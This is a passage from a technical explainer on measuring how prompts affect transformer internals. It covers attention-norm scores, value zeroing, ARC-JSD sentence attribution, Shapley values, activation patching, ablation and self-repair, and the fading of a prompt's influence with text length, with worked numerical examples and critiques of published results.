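The function *f* turns the token's incoming vector into a value vector and multiplies it by the head's slice of the output matrix. For a whole layer, the score is ‖Σₕ αⱼʰ fʰ(xⱼ)‖. Adding the heads' vectors before taking the length lets opposite contributions cancel, as they do in the model.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks and can attend to words on both sides. Earlier researchers had found that BERT gives large attention weights to a separator token at the end of each passage, but that changing these weights hardly affects its predictions. In 992 Wikipedia texts, the weight on the separator and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so a large weight usually went with a short vector. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

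To check whether the new score was better, they trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to guess which German word corresponds to each English word. In the best layer, the standard alignment error rate was 29.8% when they chose the German word with the highest weight and 25.0% when they chose the one with the highest weighted length. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5% and 60.4%. GIZA++, a program built for word alignment, had an error rate of 21.0%.

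These figures come from matching the German words with the English word that the model has just read. Matching them with the English word it is about to write gave many more errors, 41.4% in the best layer even for the weighted length. In the layer with the largest average contributions, the error rate was 25.0% for the word just read and 83.0% for the word about to be written. A large score therefore shows that a token contributes a lot at some position, but not which word the contribution is for.

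A follow-up, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), added the residual connection and the normalisation after it. It compares what a token receives from the others with what it keeps of itself:

r = ‖from other tokens‖ / (‖from other tokens‖ + ‖from itself‖)

In the models tested, *r* was well below 0.5. Context could still matter a lot, because the part a token keeps already contains context from earlier layers. Like the same-input difference, the ratio measures only what one layer adds.

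### Blanking one value

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) extends the measurement to the whole block with a method called value zeroing:

1. Run the block normally and store its output *hᵢ* at token *i*.
2. Set the value vector of token *j* to zero in every head, but keep all attention weights.
3. Recompute the attention output and the rest of the block, including the MLP, to get a new output *hᵢ′*.
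4. Take the cosine distance, 1 − cos(hᵢ, hᵢ′), as the score.

In step 3, the attention output changes by exactly Σₕ αⱼʰ fʰ(xⱼ). Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of this vector. Value zeroing measures how much this change alters the direction of the block's output, after the MLP.

Removing a token increases the attention weights on the other tokens, whereas blanking its value leaves them unchanged. In the earlier worked example, removing the prompt token with the value (0, 1) changes the head's output by (−0.5, 0.25), while blanking it changes the output by (0, 0.5). Blanking both prompt tokens changes the output by (0.25, 0.75), which is λo_prompt, whereas the full difference vector also subtracts λo_rest. Keeping the weights fixed has the advantage that a nearly inactive head stays nearly inactive when an attention sink is blanked.

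The tests used sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the word "pictures" means the blank must be "do", not "does". BERT chose the correct form in 96% of cases, or 99% after fine-tuning, so it evidently used the deciding words. Value zeroing gave these words a larger share of the total score than the alternatives did, while attention weights gave them a smaller share than random scores would.

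The second test checked whether the layers with high scores for the deciding word were also the layers where a small classifier could best distinguish "singular" from "plural" at the blank. In the third test, the researchers replaced each input word with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct verb fell. They compared this drop with each method's scores, combined over all layers. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT before and after fine-tuning.

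| Score | With the classifier's results, by layer | With the drop in probability, by word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Weighted length | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Weighted length with residual connection and normalisation | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

Including more of the block helped value zeroing but hurt the extended version of the weighted length. The middle column is based on only about a dozen layers, too few to reliably distinguish 0.65 from 0.52. Even the best correlation in the last column is weak, probably in part because replacing an input word also changes the queries and keys of other words in later layers, while value zeroing holds queries and keys fixed within each layer. The evidence comes only from BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, none of which generates text from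 left to right.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, start from the model's answer instead of a single block. They study retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system adds documents to the prompt and the model answers a question from them. Their method, ARC-JSD, looks for the sentence on which the answer depends most:

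1. Give the model the question and all sentences, and let it write an answer.
2. Delete one sentence and run the model on the remaining text, followed by the same answer.
3. At each token of the answer, compare the model's probabilities for all possible tokens with those from the full text.
4. Add up the differences over the answer, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for every sentence.

The comparison in step 3 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For two distributions *P* and *Q* with the average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

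JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/M(w))

where the sums run over all tokens *w* in the vocabulary. JSD is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no token in common. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1. If deleting an example review changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.15 bits. If it changes them to 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is less than 0.001.

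The more common Kullback–Leibler divergence compares *P* directly with *Q*, so it becomes extremely large when a token is likely under *P* but has almost no probability under *Q*. Comparing *P* with the average *M* prevents this, because the probability of a token under *M* is always at least half its probability under *P*.

Li and colleagues' argument against another alternative, total variation distance, is less convincing. They consider three tokens with probabilities of 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05. Moving 0.05 from the first to the second changes the most likely token, and moving 0.05 from the third to the second doesn't, but total variation is 0.05 in both cases. JSD does worse on this example, at 0.002 bits for the change that alters the prediction and 0.026 bits for the one that doesn't. The case for JSD therefore rests on their experiments, in which it gave better results than the other distances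 relative to the resources it used.

The tests of ARC-JSD used three sets of questions. The context averaged about 5 sentences in TyDi QA, 51 in HotpotQA and 94 in MuSiQue. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion). A result counted as correct if the highest-scoring sentence was the one that the data set lists as the source of the answer. By this standard, ARC-JSD was on average about 10.7% more accurate than the other methods. It also had a better trade-off between accuracy and computation in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B. The standard is valid only if the model relied on the listed sentence, which is likely but not certain when the model answers correctly.

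ARC-JSD runs the model once per context sentence. If the model has *P* parameters (a number here, not the distribution above) and the context has |C| sentences of *T* tokens, each run takes about 2PT|C| arithmetic operations, for a total of 2PT|C|². On MuSiQue, ARC-JSD needs about 94 runs per question. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) uses a fixed number of runs, 32 or 256 in this comparison. With 256, it needs 2.7 times as many runs as ARC-JSD on MuSiQue, which fits the reported speedup of up to three times. With 32, it needs less computation than ARC-JSD there but is less accurate.

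The published scores are useful only for ranking sentences. For the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre", the top sentence scores 41.86, but the formula allows at most one bit per token, or about ten bits for this answer. The examples must use some other scale. Li and colleagues suggest concluding that the model used no evidence if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, but it is unclear how that threshold relates to the published scores.

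### Heads and MLPs in terms of words

To find the components involved, Li and colleagues delete the top sentence and compare the output of every head and every MLP with its output on the full text. They first convert these outputs into word probabilities with the logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. It applies the model's final steps early, to an intermediate vector *a*:

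p = softmax(W_U Norm(a))

Here Norm is the final normalisation and *W_U* is the vocabulary matrix. The component's score is the JSD between the two resulting distributions, summed over the answer. Since both runs are complete, the score is a re-run difference expressed in word probabilities.

Suppose a head outputs (0.9, 0.2) on the full text and (0.3, 0.4) after the sentence is deleted, where the two entries are the scores for "positive" and "negative". RMSNorm turns these outputs into (1.38, 0.31) and (0.85, 1.13). The softmax then gives "positive" a probability of 0.75 with the sentence and 0.43 without it. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.08 bits.

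The normalisation makes this score hard to interpret. If the outputs were (0.009, 0.002) and (0.003, 0.004), a hundred times shorter, the normalised vectors and the score would be the same, but the head would add almost nothing to the residual stream. The model applies the final normalisation to the whole stream, where a short vector has little influence, while the logit lens applies it to each head separately. A nearly inactive head can therefore rank as highly as one that determines the answer.

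In Qwen2-1.5B on TyDi QA, the highest-scoring heads are mostly in the higher layers, and the highest-scoring MLPs are in the middle and higher layers. Most other combinations of model and dataset show a similar pattern, although Gemma 2 2B also has some relevant heads in lower layers on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The method may favour higher layers because the logit lens skips the layers that come after a head. An early head can influence the answer by supplying information that later layers convert into words, and the logit lens doesn't detect this.

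Li and colleagues made several checks:

- Masking the ten highest-scoring heads changed the answer's probabilities by an average JSD of 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random result varied by ±0.76, so the two are less than one such spread apart.
- In Qwen2-1.5B, they disabled heads and MLPs one at a time. Those with higher scores caused larger drops in attribution accuracy.
- In Qwen2-7B, they weakened the top five heads and MLPs whenever these moved the prediction away from the answer. The share of answers that contradicted the source fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, compared with 12.7% when they weakened random components. On 200 questions, the fall amounts to about ten answers.
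- They ranked the layers by a second measure, which is how far each layer moves the most likely word towards the word in the answer, and compared this ranking with the one from JSD.

The last check provides little support. Li and colleagues correlated each of the two rankings with the average of both, rather than with each other. Two unrelated rankings would each have a correlation of about 0.7 with their average. The published values range from 6.65 to 8.06, but a correlation can't exceed 1. If the values are ten times too large, the correct ones are about what unrelated rankings would produce, although the restriction to the top ten layers makes the exact baseline uncertain.

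Disabling components one at a time is the most informative of these checks, but it shows only whether the model depends on a component. The test used to select heads for function vectors complements it by inserting a head's output into another run, which shows whether that output can help produce the answer.

### Dividing credit when effects don't add

Deleting one sentence at a time gives misleading results when sentences overlap or depend on each other. One MuSiQue question asks for the birth date of a member of the band Ratata. The sentence with Mauro Scocco's birth date scored 18.64, but the sentence that names him as the band's singer scored 0.11. The question can't be answered without the link between Scocco and Ratata, but another sentence also connects them, so the model could still find the link when either sentence was deleted alone.

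The opposite happens when an answer needs two sentences together. For example, a HotpotQA question asks where the parent company of the grocery chain Tom Thumb is based. The passage that names the parent company scored 6.14, and the one that gives its location scored 6.73. Deleting either removes most of the support for the answer, so adding the two scores would count the same support twice.

The table shows how both problems could arise with two example reviews, *A* and *B*. The first four columns of numbers give the probability of the correct label for a new review.

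| Relationship | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Effect of deleting one from both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Effects add | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both are necessary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members, is an item's average effect over all orders in which one could add the items. For *n* items it is

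φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

where *S* runs over all sets of items that don't include *j*, and v(S) is the result with only those items present. The values always add up to the total effect, here 0.4.

The same calculation can divide a difference vector between the prompt tokens. In the worked example, the effect of the token with the value (0, 1) depends on whether the experimenter adds it first or second. Its share is the average of the two effects, (−0.58, 0.46). The other token's share is (0.08, 0.29), and the two shares add up to the full difference vector, (−0.5, 0.75).

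The Shapley value is a convention that follows from a few requirements, including that the shares add up to the total and that interchangeable items receive equal shares. These requirements are reasonable, but they don't come from the model. In the table, they give the same share, 0.2, in three situations that call for different conclusions. Someone who wants to shorten the prompt could safely delete one review in the first situation but not in the third. The effect of single deletions is therefore worth reporting alongside the Shapley value.

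Exact Shapley values also require a result for every subset of sentences. Twenty sentences have about a million subsets and 94 have about 2 × 10²⁸, so in practice researchers have to sample them.

ContextCite fits a simpler function, called a surrogate, to a sample of this kind. It deletes many different combinations of sentences and records the probability of the original answer each time. It then fits a linear formula,

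v(S) ≈ b + Σ wⱼ, summed over the sentences in S

and uses the weight *wⱼ* as the score of sentence *j*. For the first row of the table, a least-squares fit to all four results gives b = 0.6 and a weight of 0.2 for each review. It predicts 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0, so it is wrong by 0.1 every time. For the second row, the fit is perfect. The fitting error thus reveals an interaction that the weights conceal.

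With more than two sentences, surrogate weights and Shapley values can differ. If each sentence has a 50% chance of deletion, most samples contain about half the text, whereas the Shapley formula gives every set size the same total weight. Thirty-two samples also can't determine 94 weights without a further assumption, such as that most weights are zero. This may help explain why ContextCite was less accurate on MuSiQue with fewer samples.

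Li and colleagues argue that JSD avoids the smoothing of a linear surrogate because it measures the change in the answer directly. This is correct when one sentence is deleted, but deleting sentences one at a time misses redundancy completely. Their accuracy test can't show which approach divides credit among sentences better, because it checks only whether the top sentence is the expected one.

### Change by depth

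Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured how the effect of an instruction changes from layer to layer. They gave each model the same texts after two different instructions and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the input. The language models were OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and the texts included 1,920 short stories that varied in topic and emotion. They also ran the same tests with pictures on three vision-language models.

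If the rows of *X_A* and *X_B* are the states for all texts after instructions *A* and *B*, the normalised squared distance in a layer is

‖X_B − X_A‖² / ‖X_A‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries. This distance grew almost steadily with depth, from between 0.0001 and 0.01 in the early layers to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. In terms of length, the change rose from about 1–10% of the original states to about 30–100%.

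The researchers compared six kinds of instruction pairs.

| Kind of pair | Instruction A | Instruction B | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different attributes, both open questions | What topic is this text about? | What emotion does this text express? | Medium |
| Different attributes, both yes/no questions | Is this about a career? | Does this text express joy? | Medium |
| Same attribute, open and yes/no | What emotion does this text express? | Does this text express joy? | Second largest |
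| Same attribute, both yes/no | Does this text express joy? | Does this text express sadness? | Smallest |
| Irrelevant and open | What is the capital of France? | What emotion does this text express? | Largest |
| Irrelevant and yes/no | What is the capital of France? | Does this text express joy? | Largest |

The "irrelevant" instructions are factual questions unrelated to the text, such as "What is 2+2?" or a question about the capital of France, rather than random words or an empty prompt. When a sad story follows the question about France, the model prepares to output "Paris". Comparing this run with one that asks about emotion therefore measures the effects of both questions.

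The format of the answer also seems to matter. Changing an open question about emotion to a yes/no question moved the states more than changing a question about topic to one about emotion. The model is about to answer at the last token, and "yes" is a different kind of answer from the name of an emotion.

These measurements are of complete states, not of attention outputs. If *D_l* is the difference in the residual stream after block *l*, then in models that add each output directly to the stream,

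D_l = D_{l−1} + δ_attention + δ_MLP

where the last two terms are the re-run differences in the outputs of the block's attention layer and MLP, without the residual connection. *D_l* therefore accumulates the effects of all blocks so far. In Llama and Qwen, the last token belongs to the chat format and is the same after both instructions, so the difference starts at zero.

The normalised squared distance can therefore grow with depth even if deeper attention layers don't respond more strongly. Suppose every block adds (0.1, 0) to the difference while the stream keeps a length of 10. The normalised squared distance is then 0.01 after 10 blocks and 0.09 after 30. To find where the attention layers react most, an experimenter would have to measure δ_attention separately in each block.

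Raw differences would be misleading here, because the residual stream usually gets longer as more blocks add to it. Adding a difference of length 5 at right angles to a stream of length 50 turns the stream by about 6 degrees, but the same difference turns a stream of length 200 by only about 1.4 degrees.

However, the normalised distance also depends on its denominator. If the states after the two instructions are (10, 1) and (10, 2), the normalised squared distance is about 0.01. If they are (2, 1) and (2, 2), it is 0.2, even though the instruction makes the same difference. The first entry stands for a component that all states share. If this component makes up a smaller part of the stream in later layers, the normalised distance rises even when the instruction's effect does not. Repeating the measurement after subtracting the average state across both instructions from each state would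 show how much of the growth comes from this change in the shared component.

The kind of change also varies with depth. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested how much of the change one vector, shared across all texts, could explain. This vector explained the largest share overall and dominated in the early layers, while rotations, rescaling and other mixing of vector entries mattered more in later layers.

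They then inserted the predicted states into the model one layer at a time. In LLaVA-OneVision, one of the models for images, they used layer 22 of 28 to turn the question about France into a question about the number of people in a picture. In their examples, adding the single vector changed the answer from "Paris" to "two", even when the picture showed no people or five people. A rotation with uniform scaling gave the right number for most of these pictures. At that layer, one vector could therefore make the model answer with a number, but getting the number right required a change that depended on the picture.

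## Does a large difference mean that the model used the prompt?

A long difference vector shows that the prompt changed an attention layer's output, but not that the change affected the prediction, or that it did so for the reason the prompt's author intended. For instance, the five example reviews could raise accuracy just by showing that the answer should be a single word, in which case five reviews with random labels might work as well.

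The length of a difference vector is a poor guide to its effect on the model's answer. Suppose the model chooses between "positive" and "negative" using only the second entry of a state, which is the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative". Without the examples, the state is (10, −0.1), so "positive" has a probability of 0.475. Adding the difference vector (3, 0) leaves this probability unchanged. Adding (0, 0.2), which is one fifteenth as long, raises it to 0.525 and changes the answer from "negative" to "positive". Later layers can also cancel part of a change. For example, if an MLP responds to a change of (1, 0) by adding (−0.9, 0), only a tenth of the change remains.

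A prompt can also determine the answer in an unintended way. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris and then asks about the USA. The pairs fit both "capital" and "largest city", so a model that answers "New York" may have used them fully. In a related test, two Qwen3 models had to name a given country's sport. Their accuracies rose from 16% and 20% with eight examples that fitted several rules to 56% and 60% with eight that pointed to one rule.

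### Adding and removing the difference

Two experiments test whether the movement at a given layer matters for the prediction. To test whether it is sufficient, the experimenter runs the model without the prompt, adds δ to the attention output at the query token and lets the remaining layers run. To test whether it is necessary, the experimenter runs the model with the prompt and subtracts δ instead. If δ is the re-run difference, adding it gives exactly the attention output of the full run, and subtracting it gives that of the run without the prompt. Neither experiment changes the query token's incoming vector or the other tokens' states.

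| Adding δ without the prompt | Subtracting δ with the prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the prompt's effect | Removes the effect | This layer's output carries the effect, and nothing replaces it |
| Restores the effect | Changes little | Other layers carry the same information, or later layers compensate |
| Changes little | Removes the effect | The layer works only together with other changes the prompt makes |
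| Changes little | Changes little | The movement is irrelevant to this prediction, or several layers carry parts of the effect redundantly |

*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* scores such transplants by how much of the gap between two predictions they close:

R = 1 − KL(target ‖ patched) / KL(target ‖ source)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If "positive" has a probability of 0.9 in the target run, 0.5 in the source run and 0.8 in the patched run, then R is 0.90.

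The experiments used Gemma 2 2B-IT, which had to label online comments with any of five categories, such as "insult" and "threat". They compared a short original instruction with a GEPA-optimised text prompt, prompt tuning and prefix-tuning. The researchers took the residual-stream state after block 20 at the last prompt token from a run with one method and inserted it into a run with another. Averaged over both directions, this closed 92% of the gap in next-token probabilities between GEPA and prompt tuning, and 83% of the gap between GEPA and prefix-tuning.

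These figures are less impressive than they look because only five blocks follow block 20. Transplanting the state after the last block would close the whole gap by definition. The test shows that the last token's state already held most of the information needed for the next prediction, but not which earlier layer put it there. Transplanting a single layer's attention output is a harder test and reveals more about that layer.

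The average change did far worse. Adding the mean shift over many comments to the last prompt token recovered about 2% of the gain in task score, and random vectors of the same length did equally well. Adding the prefix-tuning mean at every generated token recovered about 9%. A correction computed from each comment's own state at the last block recovered 89% of prompt tuning's gain and 79% of prefix-tuning's. But the researchers fitted this correction, a matrix and a constant with 5.3 million parameters in total, to the adapted models' answers, so it may have learned the task itself. Its success therefore doesn't show that the prompts worked the same way.

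### Movement without a benefit

Adding any text, even text that is useless for the task, changes a model's internal states. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* therefore includes a control prompt of meaningless padding, matched in length. The padding lowered the task score, but the shifts it caused had much the same structure as those caused by the useful prompts. In block 6, a single average vector accounted for 95% of the squared length of the padding's shifts, compared with 96% to 98% for the three adaptation methods.

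The evidence on size is weaker. In block 18, the states with padding had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original states, so padding moved them less than GEPA (0.90), prompt tuning (0.83) or prefix-tuning (0.50). Size could have separated padding from the useful prompts in this experiment. But a change in the states would not have shown that the model had improved, since padding moved them and made the model worse. These measurements are all of the residual stream, and nobody has yet published the same control for attention outputs alone in this setting.

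### Blocking attention to the prompt

Masking the prompt from all later tokens in every layer is a broader test of whether the prompt is necessary, because it also blocks the prompt's indirect influence through other tokens. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, this masking removed the gain from all three methods, even though they received very different amounts of attention.

| Method | Attention from the last token | Accuracy after blocking |
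|---|---|---|
| GEPA, about 1,850 tokens of text | Mostly on the opening task statement and the closing format rule, with little on the label criteria between them | Slightly below the level with the original instruction |
| Prompt tuning, 20 trained vectors | Peaks at 25% in layer 7 and falls to 2% in the last layer | Back to the original level |
| Prefix-tuning, 500 trained vectors per layer | Rises from 52% to 94%, and stays at 90% to 95% while the model writes its answer | Back to the original level |

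Accuracy is the share of comments for which all five labels are right. The models differed in random seed and in the number of trained vectors, so the attention figures don't fairly compare the methods. But they do show that vectors can receive little of the attention in one layer and still have a decisive influence. Prompt tuning's vectors receive only 2% of the attention in the last layer, probably because earlier layers had already passed the vectors' influence to the comment's own tokens.

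Blocking can't show that a prompt worked for the intended reason. GEPA raised the task score from 0.28 to 0.62 when the scoring program required the labels in a fixed order, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 when order didn't matter. The second gain is about 85% smaller. The model had used the optimised instruction, but mainly to format labels it could already choose. Prompt tuning and prefix-tuning kept substantial gains when order didn't matter, with scores of about 0.80 and 0.81.

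### Compensation after a removal

Early work on circuits in language models found that removing a component often changes the answer less than expected. In 2022, Wang and colleagues disabled the heads in GPT-2 small that copy a name into the answer, and other heads did much of the copying instead. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that later layers partly made up for an ablated attention layer, and named this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda found similar self-repair across several model families in 2024, though it was incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt.

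Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation and needs no backup component. Suppose the final state is (4, 3), the first entry favours the correct answer, and one head supplied half of that entry. Removing the head leaves (2, 3), a shorter vector, so scaling it to length one shrinks it less. The scaled first entry falls from 0.80 to 0.55, whereas it would have fallen to 0.40 if the scale had stayed the same. Rushing and Nanda estimated that the final normalisation can repair up to 30% of a component's direct effect.

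A test of necessity can therefore underestimate what a layer contributed. It can also overestimate it, because a model may need a component to work at all even if that component carries no information about the prompt. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* reports a recent example in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which three experts in the early blocks produce the extreme values that attention sinks depend on. The router sends each of these experts at most 1.3 times as many tokens as it would if it divided them equally among all experts. Removing the three lowered the scores of the unadapted model, and of all but one of the adapted versions tested, to that of a model that gives no labels.

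Removing the corresponding two experts from gpt-oss-20b did much less harm. For example, the score with GEPA's prompt went from 0.755 to 0.754. Every head in gpt-oss has a learned way of attending to no token, which may substitute for the missing sinks. An ablated model should therefore also be tested on unrelated text. If it fails there too, its failure with the prompt is only weak evidence that it used the prompt.

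### Worst-case bounds

A proof can sometimes show that a change in attention is too small to matter. Tong and colleagues study instructions that never accompanied the intended task in training, such as "revert" in the sense of "reply". Their proofs compare instructions of different lengths, so they pad the shorter one and must show that the padding is harmless. They bound the change in attention, then use that bound to limit the change in the output's log-probabilities.

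The attention part is simple. Suppose every one of *m* padding tokens scores at least Δ lower than some informative token. The softmax then gives each padding token at most exp(−Δ) times that token's weight, so the padding's total share is at most

λ ≤ m · exp(−Δ)

With 200 padding tokens and Δ = 10, the share is below 0.01, and the head's output moves by less than 2% of the length of its longest value vector. With Δ = 4, the formula gives an upper bound of 3.7, which is useless because a share can't exceed one.

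Such bounds become much looser when extended through the remaining layers. A standard way to extend them is to find the largest factor *K* by which any block could stretch a difference, and multiply by *K* once per block. With *K* = 2 and 20 blocks, the bound grows about a millionfold. If each block actually stretched the difference by 5%, the difference would grow 2.7-fold.

Each block's worst-case factor applies to only one direction, and the previous block's output rarely points that way. The calculation also adds the lengths of changes that partly cancel in the model. The bound can therefore be large whether the prediction changes a lot or not at all, though a small bound guarantees that the prediction barely changes.

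### The same passage in a different place

Information from a prompt can reach the last token without reaching the other tokens where it is needed. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on reading questions with four answer options. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came after them, which is about the same as with no passage.

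The last token can attend to the passage in both orders, but the options can attend to it only when it comes first, because the causal mask blocks attention to later text. In the second order, the passage follows the options, so their states contain no information about it and the model has to compare the evidence with the options at the end of the prompt.

Ok and Lee also tested other explanations. Models recalled the options at least as accurately in the worse order, so forgetting them is an unlikely cause of the gap. BERT-like models, whose tokens can attend in both directions, showed almost no gap. A gradient-based score attributed 80% of the influence on the answer to the passage in the better order and 34% in the worse one. If that score is roughly right, the passage still affected the calculation in the worse order but didn't help the model choose.

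Their two interventions correspond to the tests of necessity and sufficiency, though they change the options' states rather than one attention output:

- In the better order, they blocked the options from attending to the passage. Accuracy fell by 26.8 points, to 42.5%.
- In the worse order, they replaced the options' states in the later half of the layers with those from the better order. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points, to 60.5%.

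The 26.8-point fall is larger than the 14.7-point gap between the orders. Both blocking and reordering prevent the options from attending directly to the passage, but with blocking they can still receive information about it through the question. Blocking should therefore have done no more harm than reordering. The extra 12 points probably reflect damage from an attention pattern that never occurred in the models' training, so 26.8 points overstates the normal benefit of letting the options attend to the passage.

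The patch closed about 40% of the gap. It left the question's states and the earlier layers unchanged, which may explain why it didn't close more. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points without any change inside the model. An experimenter who measured δ only at the last token could find that the passage had a large effect in both orders, yet miss the difference that determined the answers.

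### Fading as the text grows

A prompt's effect also depends on how far into the answer it is measured. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and compared the residual streams at matching tokens. Because the later text is identical, any difference must come from the prompts.

If attention were uniform, a prompt of 28 tokens would receive 64% of the weight after 16 further tokens and 3% after 1,024. This dilution weakens the direct route. Information also travels by relay, when a token reads an earlier token that has already absorbed something from the prompt. Let D_l(t) be the length of the difference at the *t*-th token after block *l*, and *n* the length of the longer prompt. Xiang proves that

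D_l(t) ≤ K₁ D_{l−1}(t) + (K₂/t) Σ D_{l−1}(j) + K₃ n/t

where the sum runs over the first *t* tokens after the prompt. The terms cover what the token already carried, what arrives by relay, and what the layer reads from the prompt directly. Applying the inequality block by block gives the theorem for a model with *L* blocks:

D_L(t) ≤ C n (L + ln t)^{L−1} / t

The theorem covers softmax transformers that normalise the input of each attention layer and MLP. Normalisation keeps the attention scores within fixed limits. The proof also requires that the vectors entering the normalisations, apart from the initial embeddings, never be shorter than some minimum length. Xiang checked this on the texts used, but it may not hold for every text.

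For any fixed model that meets these conditions, the prompt's influence on the next token, given the text so far, eventually vanishes, but this can take a very large number of tokens. With 12 blocks and 1,000 tokens, the fraction (L + ln t)^{L−1}/t is about 10¹¹, even before multiplying by *C*, which is enormous in trained models. In the first layers of the trained Pythia-160m, the highest and lowest scores for one query typically differ by 17 or more. A token that scores 17 higher than each of a million others would still receive 96% of the weight. The theorem is therefore consistent with current models retrieving a fact from a very long prompt.

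The measurements are more informative at practical lengths. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, with these average exponents:

| Model | α after the first block | α after the last block | Share left in the last block when *t* grows 64-fold at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, untrained | 0.73 | 0.36 | 22% |
| Pythia-160m, trained | 0.97 | 0.66 | 6% |
| Pythia-1b, untrained | 0.73 | 0.33 | 25% |
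| Pythia-1b, trained | 0.87 | 0.58 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.18 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.58 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 0.95 | 0.55 | 10% |

The difference shrank faster in trained models than in untrained ones. In the last block of the trained Pythia-160m, the decay exponent was 0.69 for prompts that differed in one word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences, so a larger initial difference didn't last longer in relative terms. In both trained Qwen models, the decay slowed in many layers towards the end of the measured range, which is a reason not to extrapolate beyond about 2,000 tokens.

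Xiang also split the attention outputs into direct and relayed parts. In the last block of the trained Pythia-160m, these parts had exponents of 0.41 and 0.23, but their sum had an exponent of 0.63. The sum shrank faster because the parts pointed in partly opposite directions late in the text. So even when one part is large, the other can cancel most of it.

To test the cause, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grew with the length of the text, enough to offset dilution under uniform attention. The last-block exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25. Giving the same boost to an equally long stretch of the later text lowered it only to 0.53. Both changes disrupted the model's normal behaviour and made it worse at predicting the text, raising its perplexity by 16% and 10% respectively. When Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was told to answer only in French, a milder boost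 raised the share of long answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%, so the model could still use the instruction that dilution had weakened.

When the model writes its own text, a prompt can also affect later text through the words already generated. A French prompt leads to French words, which lead to more French words even if the model no longer uses the prompt. In a small test with three scenes, a classifier given only a short stretch of generated text could still identify the prompt's language after 512 tokens, with 81% accuracy for Qwen and 84% for Pythia (chance is 50%). It could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre.

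All these models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and in the main measurements the later text was unrelated to the prompts. A question at token 1,000 about the prompt could make a head attend to the prompt again and bring the difference back.

A difference vector at one token therefore describes the prompt's effect only at that token. The difference can be large at the first token of an answer even if the instruction soon loses its effect, and it can be close to zero at the thousandth even though the prompt determined the language of the answer so far. Xiang measured at intervals that doubled from 16 tokens to 1,024 or more, using the same later text in both runs to separate the prompt's remaining internal influence from its influence through the text.

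Using several continuations also helps, as does reporting both the average length of the differences and the length of their average. In the deeper layers of the trained Pythia-160m, the length of the average difference shrank with exponents of 0.58 to 0.67, while the typical length of the individual differences shrank more slowly, with exponents of 0.52 to 0.57. Part of the apparent fading occurred because differences that pointed in different directions after different continuations partly cancelled in the average, though they could still affect the predictions in each one.
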